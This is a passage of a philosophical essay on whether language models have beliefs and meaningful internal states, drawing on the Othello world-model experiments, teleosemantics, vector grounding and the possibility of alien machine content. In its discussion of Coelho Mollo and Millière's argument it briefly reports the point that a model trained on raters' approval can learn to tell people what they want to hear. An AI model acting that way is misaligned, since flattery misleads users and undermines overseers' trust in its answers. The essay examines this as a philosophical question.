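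A failure may have another explanation, though. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception, not with thinking. People make odd mistakes too, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it should be Noah. Isolated failures therefore prove little, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a mental ability. For an invented name, the relevant pattern would be the chatbot repeatedly losing track of what the name was for.

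The other debunking strategy appeals to how models came to behave as they do. In one version, beliefs are superfluous because training to predict the next token explains everything a model writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the training explanation competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is better than it. Explaining a woman's behavior by her neurons doesn't normally compete with explaining it by her reasons. Prediction doesn't exclude reasoning either, since a system might reason in order to predict how an argument about Socrates ends. And because "it predicts the next token" is true whatever a model writes, we can't use it to work out in advance what the model will do.

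They allow that training may fully explain why models report conscious experiences, because human writing contains many such reports. Likewise, if GPT-4 later wrote "I was thinking of Robespierre all along", that would be weak evidence that it had intended that answer, because people in its training text say such things at the end of guessing games. Consistent hints before it revealed the answer would be better evidence.

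The other version of this strategy uses a model's history to rule out mental states. Emily Bender and colleagues argue that a model's text expresses no communicative intent, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could learn to represent what people intend while learning to predict their words, or from feedback on its answers. They add that cognitive science has established few conditions that every mind must meet. This is a fair reply to the claim that models can't have intentions, but it isn't evidence that they do. The film crew objection is different because it gives a reason to put less weight on fluent text, regardless of what conditions a mind must meet.

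They think people's readiness to attribute beliefs and desires to models is some evidence that models have them, though further findings could overturn it. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They suggest an undemanding account of belief, taken from Fodor, in which believing something means having an internal state with that content that plays the usual part in causing behaviour.

This account requires little in the way of experience, but it takes content for granted. For GPT-4 to have intended, in a similar sense, to name Robespierre, an internal state about him must have helped to produce the text. Consistent hints could suggest such a state, and researchers could look for it in the network. Cappelen and Dever doubt that researchers' tools would be enough. Researchers can generate the image that most strongly activates one part of an image classifier, and they may see a dog's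 snout in it. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and something about the network has to make it an image of a snout. To say what that is, researchers would need a theory of content, which Cappelen and Dever did without when they started from ChatGPT's answers.

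## A network trained on board-game moves

Researchers who wanted to find out whether GPT-4 had an internal state about Robespierre would have to search an enormous network trained on many kinds of text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a much simpler case in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on records of Othello games, then looked for internal states that represented the board.

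In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if three squares in a row contain, in order, no disc, a white disc and a black disc, Black can play on the empty square and turn the white disc black. If the middle disc were already black, that move would trap nothing in that direction. Discs can change colour many times, so a list of who played where doesn't directly show who holds each square now.

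The network's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. Li and colleagues didn't give it the rules or a board, or tell it that C4 is next to B4. It only had to predict the next word in a game record. Most of the evidence comes from a network trained on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that open at C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

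### Reading the board from the network's activity

For each move in a record, each layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Their best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and about 26% on an untrained one.

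Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the trained network's activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and calculated the board from that list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt. Untrained networks provide a test, because their activity also preserves some information about the moves, and probes couldn't recover the board from it. This is good evidence that the trained network does much of the calculation itself, though training might also have made the moves easier for a probe to read.

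A linear probe can do much less by itself, since it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network, with the same weights, but trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

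A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's. To recover the disc's colour from its ownership, a probe has to treat the same evidence as favouring black on one turn and white on the next, which a weighted sum can't do. The network predicts moves for both players, so recording ownership lets it treat every turn the same way.

This correction is awkward for the view that a state gets its content from the label researchers give it. On that view, the network's states were about colours in 2022 and about ownership in 2023, although nobody had changed the network's weights. It is more natural to say that the first label was slightly wrong. Someone who thinks the states have no content can still treat both labels as descriptions of a correlation, one neater than the other.

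### Changing a square

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then let the network finish its calculation and checked whether its predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, they compared them with the network's ten most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity in each layer. When they used this method to erase a disc, the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

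The network doesn't always depend on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often reached the right moves in a layer before the one where their probes could read every square correctly. By then most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so shortcuts may be enough. But changing a square still changed the predictions late in the game. Goldstein and Levinstein mention work by Jennifer Lin and colleagues suggesting that the network gets from the board to the moves through thousands of narrow rules, which is still a way of using the board, though an untidy one.

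*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the generated games, each model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations, so they tested how closely one model's activity could be mapped onto another's. They found a very close match and regard it as stronger evidence for an internal board. The match is stronger evidence that different models arrive at the same structure, but it doesn't settle what that structure represents, an objection Landau and Keren raised to such comparisons in general. The experiments that change a square are more informative about what the structure represents.

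The results are worse for a network that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 human championship games. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a further test of such a network by Vafa and colleagues. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. So a probe may recover the board state from a network that doesn't use that state consistently.

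### The board, the moves or patterns in text

The state that Nanda and colleagues' probe decodes as "D3 is yours" might represent the opponent's disc on D3. It might instead represent that the record of moves is one of the many that leave an opponent's disc there, or only that certain words are likely to come next.

Information alone can't settle whether a state in the network represents a disc on the board or the record of moves. The rules determine the board from the moves, so a state that carries information about one also carries information about the other. A simple causal theory has a different problem, because the moves lead to both the board and the state, but the board doesn't cause the state. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar example from Stampe, in which a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. If the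 barometer can represent the storm, the network can represent a board that has never affected it.

Fodor's test for dogs and foxes seems to support the view that the state represents the record of moves, since the state's link to the board depends on its link to the moves. Someone who thinks it represents the board can answer that an enormous number of records produce the state, and that what they have in common is the opponent's disc on D3.

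Li and colleagues' most useful experiment here used 1,000 boards that no series of legal moves can produce. When they altered the network's activity to match one of these boards, its predictions fitted the board with an average of only 0.06 errors. No legal record corresponds to such a board, so it is hard to describe the later layers as responding to a state that stands for a record. They seem to take each square separately and combine the squares as the rules require. Under a theory that ties content to history, content can't be read directly off an artificial change like this, but applying the theory does require knowing how later layers use the state, and the experiment is good evidence about that.

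In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the board from the record of moves in another way. They trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant in which a move turns over only the outermost trapped discs, so the same record can lead to two different boards. They could control which rules a network applied to such a record by changing the part of its activity that distinguishes the two games. The network's predictions therefore can't depend on the record alone.

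On Cummins's theory, content depends on a match in structure, and the network's states match the board well. A separate probe for each square would work even if the states had nothing in common. But Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and they look for structure that the states share, in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Chawla and colleagues trained another network on ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. The directions in its activity that represented the two boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98. The same procedure gave random directions a similarity of only 0.68.

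Structure alone can't determine which square a network's state represents, though. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules the same, so the network's state for C4 matches F5 equally well, and something else has to connect it with C4. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for what links an internal model to its subject, and includes among them the human-made convention that assigns each word in a record to a square. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what a structural theory would require of models that deal only in text, where this link is harder to establish.

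An interpretationist can say that the network believes D3 is the opponent's if attributing that belief helps to predict its moves. Such attributions help a great deal with the network trained on generated games and less with the championship network, which can treat the same board position as two different ones. On theories that ground content in experience, neither network represents anything unless it has experience, and these experiments provide no evidence about whether either does.

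The view that the network represents only patterns in text is hard to dismiss. Goldstein and Levinstein think the network does represent the board, but they observe that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, which allows some strings of moves and forbids others. Nobody played the 20 million generated games, so there were no discs for the network's internal states to be about. At most, the states are about positions in the way that two people playing by post share a position even if neither has set up a board. Such a position is more than a pattern in text, because very different records of moves can lead to the same one. But evidence that a network represents game positions gives only limited support to the claim that a language model represents things in the world such as ducks.

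### Whether training selects a state

Teleosemantic theories also require a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have set for representation: carrying information, affecting behaviour, taking part in sensible reasoning, matching the world's structure and arising through selection. They argue that language models meet all five, though some only to a degree. They count training as selection because it keeps the weights that reduce error. Natural selection works on random variation, while training moves the weights directly towards lower error, but they don't think this difference matters, since both processes provide a standard of success.

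A bigger difference is that natural selection favours some organisms over others, while training usually modifies a single network. Dretske's account of learning is a closer fit, because in his example conditioning strengthens the link from an animal's state to its behaviour. The usual rule for changing a weight in a neural network works in a similar way. For one training example, the change is

Δ*w* = −*η* × *a* × *δ*

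Here *a* is the activity of the unit that sends the signal, *δ* is how fast the loss would rise if the receiving unit got more input, and the step size *η* is a small positive number. The connection grows stronger if the sending unit tends to be active when more input to the receiving unit would reduce the loss. For example, if a unit's activity correlates with an opponent's disc on D3, and that disc matters to the next move, training strengthens the connection because of that correlation. This is very close to what Dretske meant by recruiting a state for what it indicates.

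The Othello experiments provide much of the evidence that training selected the network's internal states for their effect on its predictions. Probes can't read the board well from these states before training but can afterwards, and the predictions depend on them. Training adjusts whatever affects the predictions, so it very probably shaped the states for that effect. But comparing the network before and after training doesn't show the selection taking place. A better test would follow the states during training and check whether the connections from them grew stronger as they began to improve the predictions.

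### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use the Othello network in a more general argument about language models. They adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that work on vectors instead of symbols, and call the connection with the world that a vector needs "referential grounding". To have it, a state must carry information about what it represents, and evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying that information, which the system then uses.

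A model can meet the first requirement by getting information about uranium from other people's writing, much as Luke learned of Peano from an article. The second requirement is harder to meet, because training a model to predict words doesn't obviously select states for carrying information about anything else.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on later training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods, and engineers then adjust the model to make the preferred answers more probable. The adjustment favours internal states that help the model give true answers by carrying information about the facts. Those states then have the function of carrying that information, even if the model still makes many mistakes.

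This argument is weakest in its reliance on judges, who prefer the answers they believe to be true. If they share a false belief, a state that tracks their opinion will do better in training than one that tracks the facts, as with the mislabelled borrowers. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that the raters' approval is itself a fact, which a model can track very accurately by telling people what they want to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges mostly approve of true answers because they have looked up the facts, so the facts still explain most of the training's success. That reply is fair when judges do check, but not when they go by their impressions. The argument is stronger when training doesn't depend on opinion, as when engineers train a model by running the programs it writes.

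Their second argument is more tentative and concerns prediction alone. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. The Othello network is their best example. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, because ordinary conversation has no standard as clear as whether an Othello move is legal.

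The two arguments can give different results for identical networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has learned only to predict text but, by an extraordinary coincidence, has the same weights as a model also trained for accuracy. On their view, the first model has whatever content it got from learning to predict text, but lacks the content the other got from the later training. This is hard to believe, since the two models would answer every question alike, but anyone who accepts that Swampman has no thoughts has already accepted something similar.

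### Bodies and senses

Giving a language model eyes and hands may not be enough to give its words meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to reply in place of one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it. Harnad had proposed connecting symbols with sensory representations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this only connects one representation with another, and that the sensory one must also get its content from somewhere.

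They argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. On their view, the robot's body therefore adds nothing to the content of the model's states. Other systems, such as RT-2, are trained on data about a robot's actions, which can select states for carrying information about the objects the robot has to handle. The content therefore depends on whether dealings with the world affect the training.

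They are less convincing about CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They doubt that it represents the things in the pictures, because its training rewards only successful matching. But the Othello network's training rewarded only successful prediction. If keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves, keeping track of dogs may be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with the word "dog". Their reasoning about Othello therefore makes it more likely than they allow that CLIP represents the things in the pictures.

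### Why they call the content intrinsic

People write the text and choose the goals used to train language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the resulting content intrinsic, by which they mean only that it doesn't depend on an interpreter. They accept that a model's states about uranium, like most people's thoughts about it, depend on the meaningful words of others.

In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeated that what matters is whether training selected a system's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that a PID controller, a common device that can hold an oven at a set temperature, also meets this condition. Engineers adjust both the controller and the language model, and people judge whether each succeeds.

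A PID controller is more like a fuel gauge than like the Othello network, because engineers build it around quantities whose meaning they already know, such as the gap between the actual and desired temperature. Nobody chose the Othello network's categories of "mine" and "yours", and researchers first looked for "black" and "white" instead.

Kryszak is right that people set the standard of success, but so does an experimenter who trains a laboratory animal. In the Othello training, a program compared each prediction with the next move in the record, so no person judged the predictions. The objection applies more strongly to chatbots that learn from people's preferences, because a person's opinion can affect every correction.

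### Word vectors and simple formats

Teleosemantics has also been applied to Word2Vec, an early and widely used method that gives each word a single vector, called an embedding, based on the words that occur near it. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* uses a theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "duck" is about the use of the word "duck", not about ducks. Mallory also thinks that embeddings both describe and direct, as a honeybee's dance does when it shows other bees where nectar is and sends them to it.

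This doesn't conflict with the claim that the Othello network represents the board. In Word2Vec, the part that uses an embedding only has to predict nearby words, so facts about nearby words explain its success. In the Othello network, later layers combine the states for many squares, and who holds each square explains their success across a vast number of positions. The same theory can therefore give different answers for different states. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle and several formats, so we shouldn't expect a single answer for a whole network.

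That possibility matters for larger models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activity of Llama 2. If later layers use the location of Paris only to predict which place names occur together, the state might be about text, by Mallory's reasoning. If they also use it to work out distances and directions, the state is more plausibly about where Paris is. Probes can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to change the encoded location and see which of the model's answers changed.

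Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models model the text they learned from, not human abilities. He thinks human language relies on richer formats than linear ones, and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, support linear formats at best. "Linear" here describes how a network processes information, not whether a linear probe can read it. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, and don't directly represent the world.

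Both conclusions could be true even if the network has states about a board. An Othello position is just a list of 64 values, which doesn't need a rich format. Klein and Ruyant also ask what a whole language model is a model of, as one might ask which bridge a scale model represents. A scale model can contain a working strain gauge, whose reading isn't about the bridge just because the model is.

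### Content without the means to correct it

Reynolds doesn't deny that language models' states have content, but he argues that having content doesn't give a system what he calls corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. A system has that ability only if changes in the facts can reach it, it has a check that doesn't repeat the original error, and it can act on what the check finds. A model trained on text benefits from corrections that people made in the past, but once training ends, new facts can reach it only through something like a search engine, a camera or a user. Reynolds regards Othello as an unusually favourable case because the record of moves fully determines the board. By contrast, what people have written about a river doesn't determine how high the water is today.

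Even in Othello, the record of a game can be wrong. A player might put a disc on E3, for example, and someone copying out the game might write D3. If D3 was an illegal move, the network's activity may show that something is wrong. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones. Their simpler measure, based on how much the activity changes from one move to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A researcher could use such a sign to question the record, but the network can't check the record against the board.

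If D3 was legal too, there is no sign of a mistake, and the network represents a position that never occurred in the game. It isn't clear that this is an error by the network. Its training compared every prediction with the record and never with the actual game. That training could not have selected the network's states for tracking the game where the two differ, so on a teleosemantic theory they represent the position that follows from the record, and only the copyist was wrong. To give a network states that represent the actual game, engineers would have to train it on cases where the record and the game differ and reward it for getting the game right. Judges who check a chatbot's answers against the facts provide some training of this kind. This is a better reason to take Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument seriously than anything in the Othello experiments.

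## Outputs with no human translation

The Othello network's states matched ideas that any player has, such as "mine" and "yours". In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider systems whose states might match nothing in human thought. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports, social media posts and traffic records. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some of the things that have it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

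If these cases share a parasite that nobody has described, we only need a name for it. But the common factor might not be a disease, a form of violence or anything else our words can describe, even in combination. The system's output would then have alien content, meaning content that no human word or thought expresses.

We would still know what sort of content it was. The system sorts things by whether they have the factor, as we sort mushrooms by whether they are poisonous, so people might learn the category from examples. People have no such help with the map-maker that Cappelen and Dever describe next. Its engineers let it redesign its methods, and it gradually adopts stranger projections and geometries, mixes distances with dates and political relations, and uses symbols that depend on one another for their meaning. Eventually nobody can read its maps or even tell that they are maps.

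In Cappelen and Dever's third case, GPT-3 writes ordinary-looking English sentences, but this doesn't guarantee that the sentences have their English contents. If they mean anything, they might express constraints on probabilities, or rules for updating some kind of record that people have never used. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that GPT-3 is like this, and the history that links a chatbot's "Peano" to Peano is a reason to think it isn't. But that reason depends on a theory of reference, and they are right that the spelling of the words doesn't provide it.

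### Different contents and different sources of content

These examples concern what a machine's states mean, whereas a theory of content explains what gives them that meaning. Cappelen and Dever note that either can be alien without the other, so the examples alone don't show that machines need their own theory of content.

Suppose the data-mining system learned its category from sample cases, and its output refers to whatever property nearly all the samples share. Kripke explained the reference of the word "gold" in roughly this way. The output's content would be alien, but a theory developed for human language would explain how the output got it.

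An AI system's sentence could mean the same as a person's even if something different determines its meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied some of its training text, extracts and stores text from websites. Nothing like that determines what people mean by the sentence, but GPT-3's sentence could still mean that snow is white.

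So discovering a machine with alien contents wouldn't by itself show that we need a new theory. Cappelen and Dever have a different argument for a new theory, which starts from the evidence for externalism. Kripke relied on speakers' judgements, such as that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel if Schmidt had proved the theorem. If speakers had instead judged that the name referred to whoever proved the theorem, a descriptive theory would have been right about their language. The right theory therefore depends on contingent facts about speakers, and machines may differ from people in those respects.

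A footnote in the same paper raises a difficulty for this argument. Speakers' judgements might make a theory true of their language, or only be evidence for it. If they are only evidence, speakers with unusual judgements could be wrong about their own words. If they make the theory true, something inside the speakers determines which theory applies, which looks like internalism again at a higher level.

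Eklund thinks externalism may still hold for every possible speaker. If it does, a theory of content for machines could give intentions or web archives a different role than a theory for humans does, but it couldn't make content depend only on what happens inside a network.

### How strange a language can be

Eklund finds three degrees of strangeness in these examples: odd predicates, unfamiliar parts of sentences, and sentences without truth conditions. He thinks odd predicates are a shallow difference and the other two are deep ones.

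Eklund models odd predicates on Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. A machine could have a single word for this, or for something so complicated that no person could learn it. The word would still be a predicate, true of some things and false of others. The lifespan factor is no stranger than such a predicate. Eklund doesn't call a language with such words alien, because it differs from ours only in which properties it has words for.

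A language would differ more deeply if its sentences had unfamiliar parts. In "Lucie is poor", one part picks out a person and the other describes her. The philosopher Peter Sullivan, following Frank Ramsey, imagines a language whose expressions are all of one type, so that a sentence might look like "Socrates Plato". But this could mean that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, which English can also express. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls this the disguise objection, because a language that looks alien may be a familiar one in disguise. Explaining an alien sentence in English makes it seem familiar, but without an explanation, listeners may doubt that it means anything.

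Agustín Rayo has a better candidate, a language in which each string of symbols as a whole determines which possible situations it fits, but none of the symbols names or describes anything. Similarly, two coordinates fix a point on a chart, though neither number names anything there. But Eklund points out that pairing strings with situations is easy, and that someone could doubt whether it is enough to make the strings represent anything.

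Some ordinary sentences have no truth conditions. "Ouch" expresses pain without being true or false, and some philosophers think that moral sentences express attitudes in a similar way. A language would be strange, though, if it described the world but its sentences were judged by some standard other than truth. If that standard were provability, for example, a sentence would be correct only if someone could prove it, and speakers would have no use for the idea that an unprovable sentence might still be true.

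These deeper differences are harder for existing theories to explain than "grue" is. Kripke's account of names can't explain a language without names. Teleosemantics has less difficulty, because the signal in Millikan's frog is true or false even though it has no subject or predicate. But the theory would need to change if a machine's sentences described the world without being true or false.

Eklund believes that languages with no human translation are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason why they shouldn't be. It would be surprising if human languages happened to cover every possible kind. This is a sensible default, but it is no reason to expect that an actual machine uses an untranslatable language.

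An unreadable output does not show that a system's contents are unfamiliar to us. *Alien Structure* (Mahant, 2025), a review of Eklund's book of the same name, reports Eklund's argument that maps and sentences may express the same kind of content in different vehicles. An encrypted street map is unreadable, but it still represents streets. A system that produces maps we cannot read might have equally familiar contents.

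Conversely, sentences that look familiar could have alien contents. Eklund considers the work of Gabe Dupre, who agrees with Noam Chomsky that people learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Neural networks use general methods of learning, so perhaps their sentences only look like English and lack its structure. Eklund treats this as speculation, and he accepts that a general learner could acquire English with its usual structure. He thinks the idea is more plausible for a language that AI systems develop by themselves.

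Mahant adds that we can't tell alien contents from familiar ones by looking at the sentences, and may have to study how their users think and what conventions they follow. Experiments can reveal unusual uses of a word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a new word to Gemma, a small language model from Google. They trained only the vector for that word, so that requests for "a [new word] answer" produced replies of one sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, it included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also reduced the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

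Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models treat it as a word for brevity and people don't. This is good evidence that models can respond to an English word in a way that doesn't match its meaning in English. But brevity is a familiar idea, so the content isn't alien. The effect also depends on an odd phrase, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might guess she should leave things out.

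### Matching contents and learning them

If no human content matches the content of a machine's outputs, we can't translate them. A follower of Davidson may object that an interpreter can always find a translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see clearly that a system was sorting things and still find that none of our categories matched its groupings. Davidson's method also relies on beliefs and desires, which the system may not have. Cappelen and Dever suggest two substitutes for translation, which they call bridging and integration.

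Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful. The human content might be similar to the alien content or be part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Contents of different kinds can also match systematically. For example, "ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. Someone who took every "ouch" as a report would mistake the kind of remark but still know who was in pain. We can match the two because we know what both remarks are for. With a machine, we would first have to find out what its contents do, so bridging already requires some theory of how the machine comes to have them.

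The same method could help people instruct a machine. If the machine has no concept of harm, engineers can't simply tell it never to harm anyone. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of the machine's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing.

Integration means learning to use the alien content ourselves. We could easily introduce the word "gloobish" and define it as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this gives us very little. Someone could likewise define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and still have no idea what they mean. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. People often acquire a technical term by deferring to those who know more about the subject, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that anyone can defer to a machine that may not know anything. Cappelen and Deutsch argue elsewhere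 that sharing content doesn't require deference, so Cappelen can avoid this problem.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, thinks we can use such definitions to make a new word of ours stand for whatever an alien word stands for, and even to give it the same logical form. If this works, human languages can represent anything that an alien language can. Eklund had already objected that our word wouldn't represent the thing in the same way. Richardson answers that the remaining difference is one of understanding. An alien speaker who hears the word thinks of the thing directly, whereas we would know only that the word stands for it. On his account, a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that human languages don't require, or uses the ones they do require in a fundamentally different way.

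We probably can't give a word a logical form we can't describe, and Richardson admits that doing so may be impossible in practice. But his distinction explains why the easy definition of "gloobish" is disappointing. It also implies that the prospects for integration depend partly on what people can learn.

Chess provides some evidence about that. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable. By Eklund's standard, the concepts probably weren't alien, since a new pattern in chess needs only a new predicate. The grandmasters also shared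 a board, rules and an aim with AlphaZero, and people may share much less with the map-maker.

Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words for machine concepts. A new word would remind researchers that a state they might otherwise label "sentiment" may differ from the human idea. But Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may be describable at length in existing words. They defend new words largely as a convenience, just as the word "house" saves us from describing a house every time we mention one. If they are right, machine concepts have human translations, though often clumsy ones.

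### Recognising content

Before anyone tries to match or learn a machine's contents, they need some reason to think it has any. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that their pet rock is saying that it's snowing. A friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and isn't part of any chain of speakers. The owner replies that those requirements come from theories about humans, and that rocks get their content from the position of their quartz crystals. Anyone who proposes a separate theory for machines has to explain why it is better than the owner's theory about rocks.

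Cappelen and Dever suggest starting from what kind of thing content is, and they compare it to a recession. A society without money or jobs could have a recession, because a slump in barter would slow its economic growth, but everybody needing a haircut could not be a recession. Similarly, if content is a matter of truth conditions, its source must explain why a sentence is true in some situations and not in others. The crystals can't explain this for a sentence about snow, because they stay where they are whether or not it snows.

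This test doesn't work if the machine's contents have no truth conditions, so Cappelen and Dever then look at what content is for. Among people, content helps to explain actions and assess reasoning. They imagine a system that guides the global economy and whose outputs supposedly have strange contents, namely probabilities over sets of strategies for certain games. These probabilities might count as contents if they best explained how well the system did its job. For even stranger systems, Cappelen and Dever would ask what explanation and assessment are for, and so on up the hierarchy that Eklund objects to.

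A separate theory of content for machines can drop only some of the criteria we use to recognise content. If it drops too many, someone could use the same reasoning to claim that a rock has content. The theory therefore has to keep some connection with what content does for people, which limits how separate it can be.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for alien contents by experiment. It separates locating a state from interpreting it, because researchers might know when a state is active and what happens when they change it, yet have no human concept for what it represents. One hypothetical example is a state that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. All three involve an expectation that someone later has to revise, but the model might be tracking something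 more exact that the cases share.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that many such states could exist. Each way of dividing a network's possible states into two groups is a distinction the network might draw. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits, and no language has a short description for each. If a network had infinitely many states, some distinctions would have no finite description. But the same calculation applies to ten neurons that can each be on or off. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions mean nothing to the system. Their examples are hypothetical, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether a trained network uses any distinctions that people can't describe.

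Proponents of a separate theory of content for AI rightly point out that existing research mostly looks for human concepts, because probes need labels and people supply them. They propose looking for a stable state that has measurable effects but no satisfactory human description. However, researchers may just not have thought of the right description yet. The Othello network's states seemed complicated until researchers tried the labels "mine" and "yours". Measurable effects don't guarantee content either, since a state can change what a network does without being about anything.

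### Proposals from 2026

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference talk, considers whether existing theories of internal representation apply to AI systems unchanged, need important changes, or must be replaced by something substantially different. It argues that they probably don't apply unchanged, because networks learn from texts and photographs made by people, and because their training may not be the right kind of selection. An adapted theory would have to show that a network's states are about the world and not just about human representations of it.

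A theory that still relied on information and selection would be an adaptation of the old ones rather than a completely new theory. But abandoning both would give researchers less reason to study networks with methods from cognitive science, which assume the older notion of representation. The talk nevertheless encourages philosophers to develop new theories so that others can test them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière relied on mainstream theories to argue for intrinsic content, but they also allow in their 2026 post that the best theory for networks may be substantially different. They think it must still distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. These demands are sensible, and the theory about quartz crystals meets none of them. But philosophers already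 make much the same demands of theories for people. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that networks' unusual training may give them partly or fully alien contents. If every theory has to explain error, even those contents must be able to be wrong in some way.

Agents that combine language models with memory, search and other tools raise a further question. Suppose one model plans a trip and records in a file that the 9:15 train is full, and the next day another model reads the file and books a later train. The content might belong to one of the models, to the planning component or to the whole process over two days. The words in the file can have their English meanings for the same reasons as a chatbot's "Peano". It is harder to assign content to the internal states, because each model has its own training and the system may never have been trained as a whole. Coelho Mollo and Millière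 suggest that we may need a modular theory, in which different components get their contents through different histories and functions.

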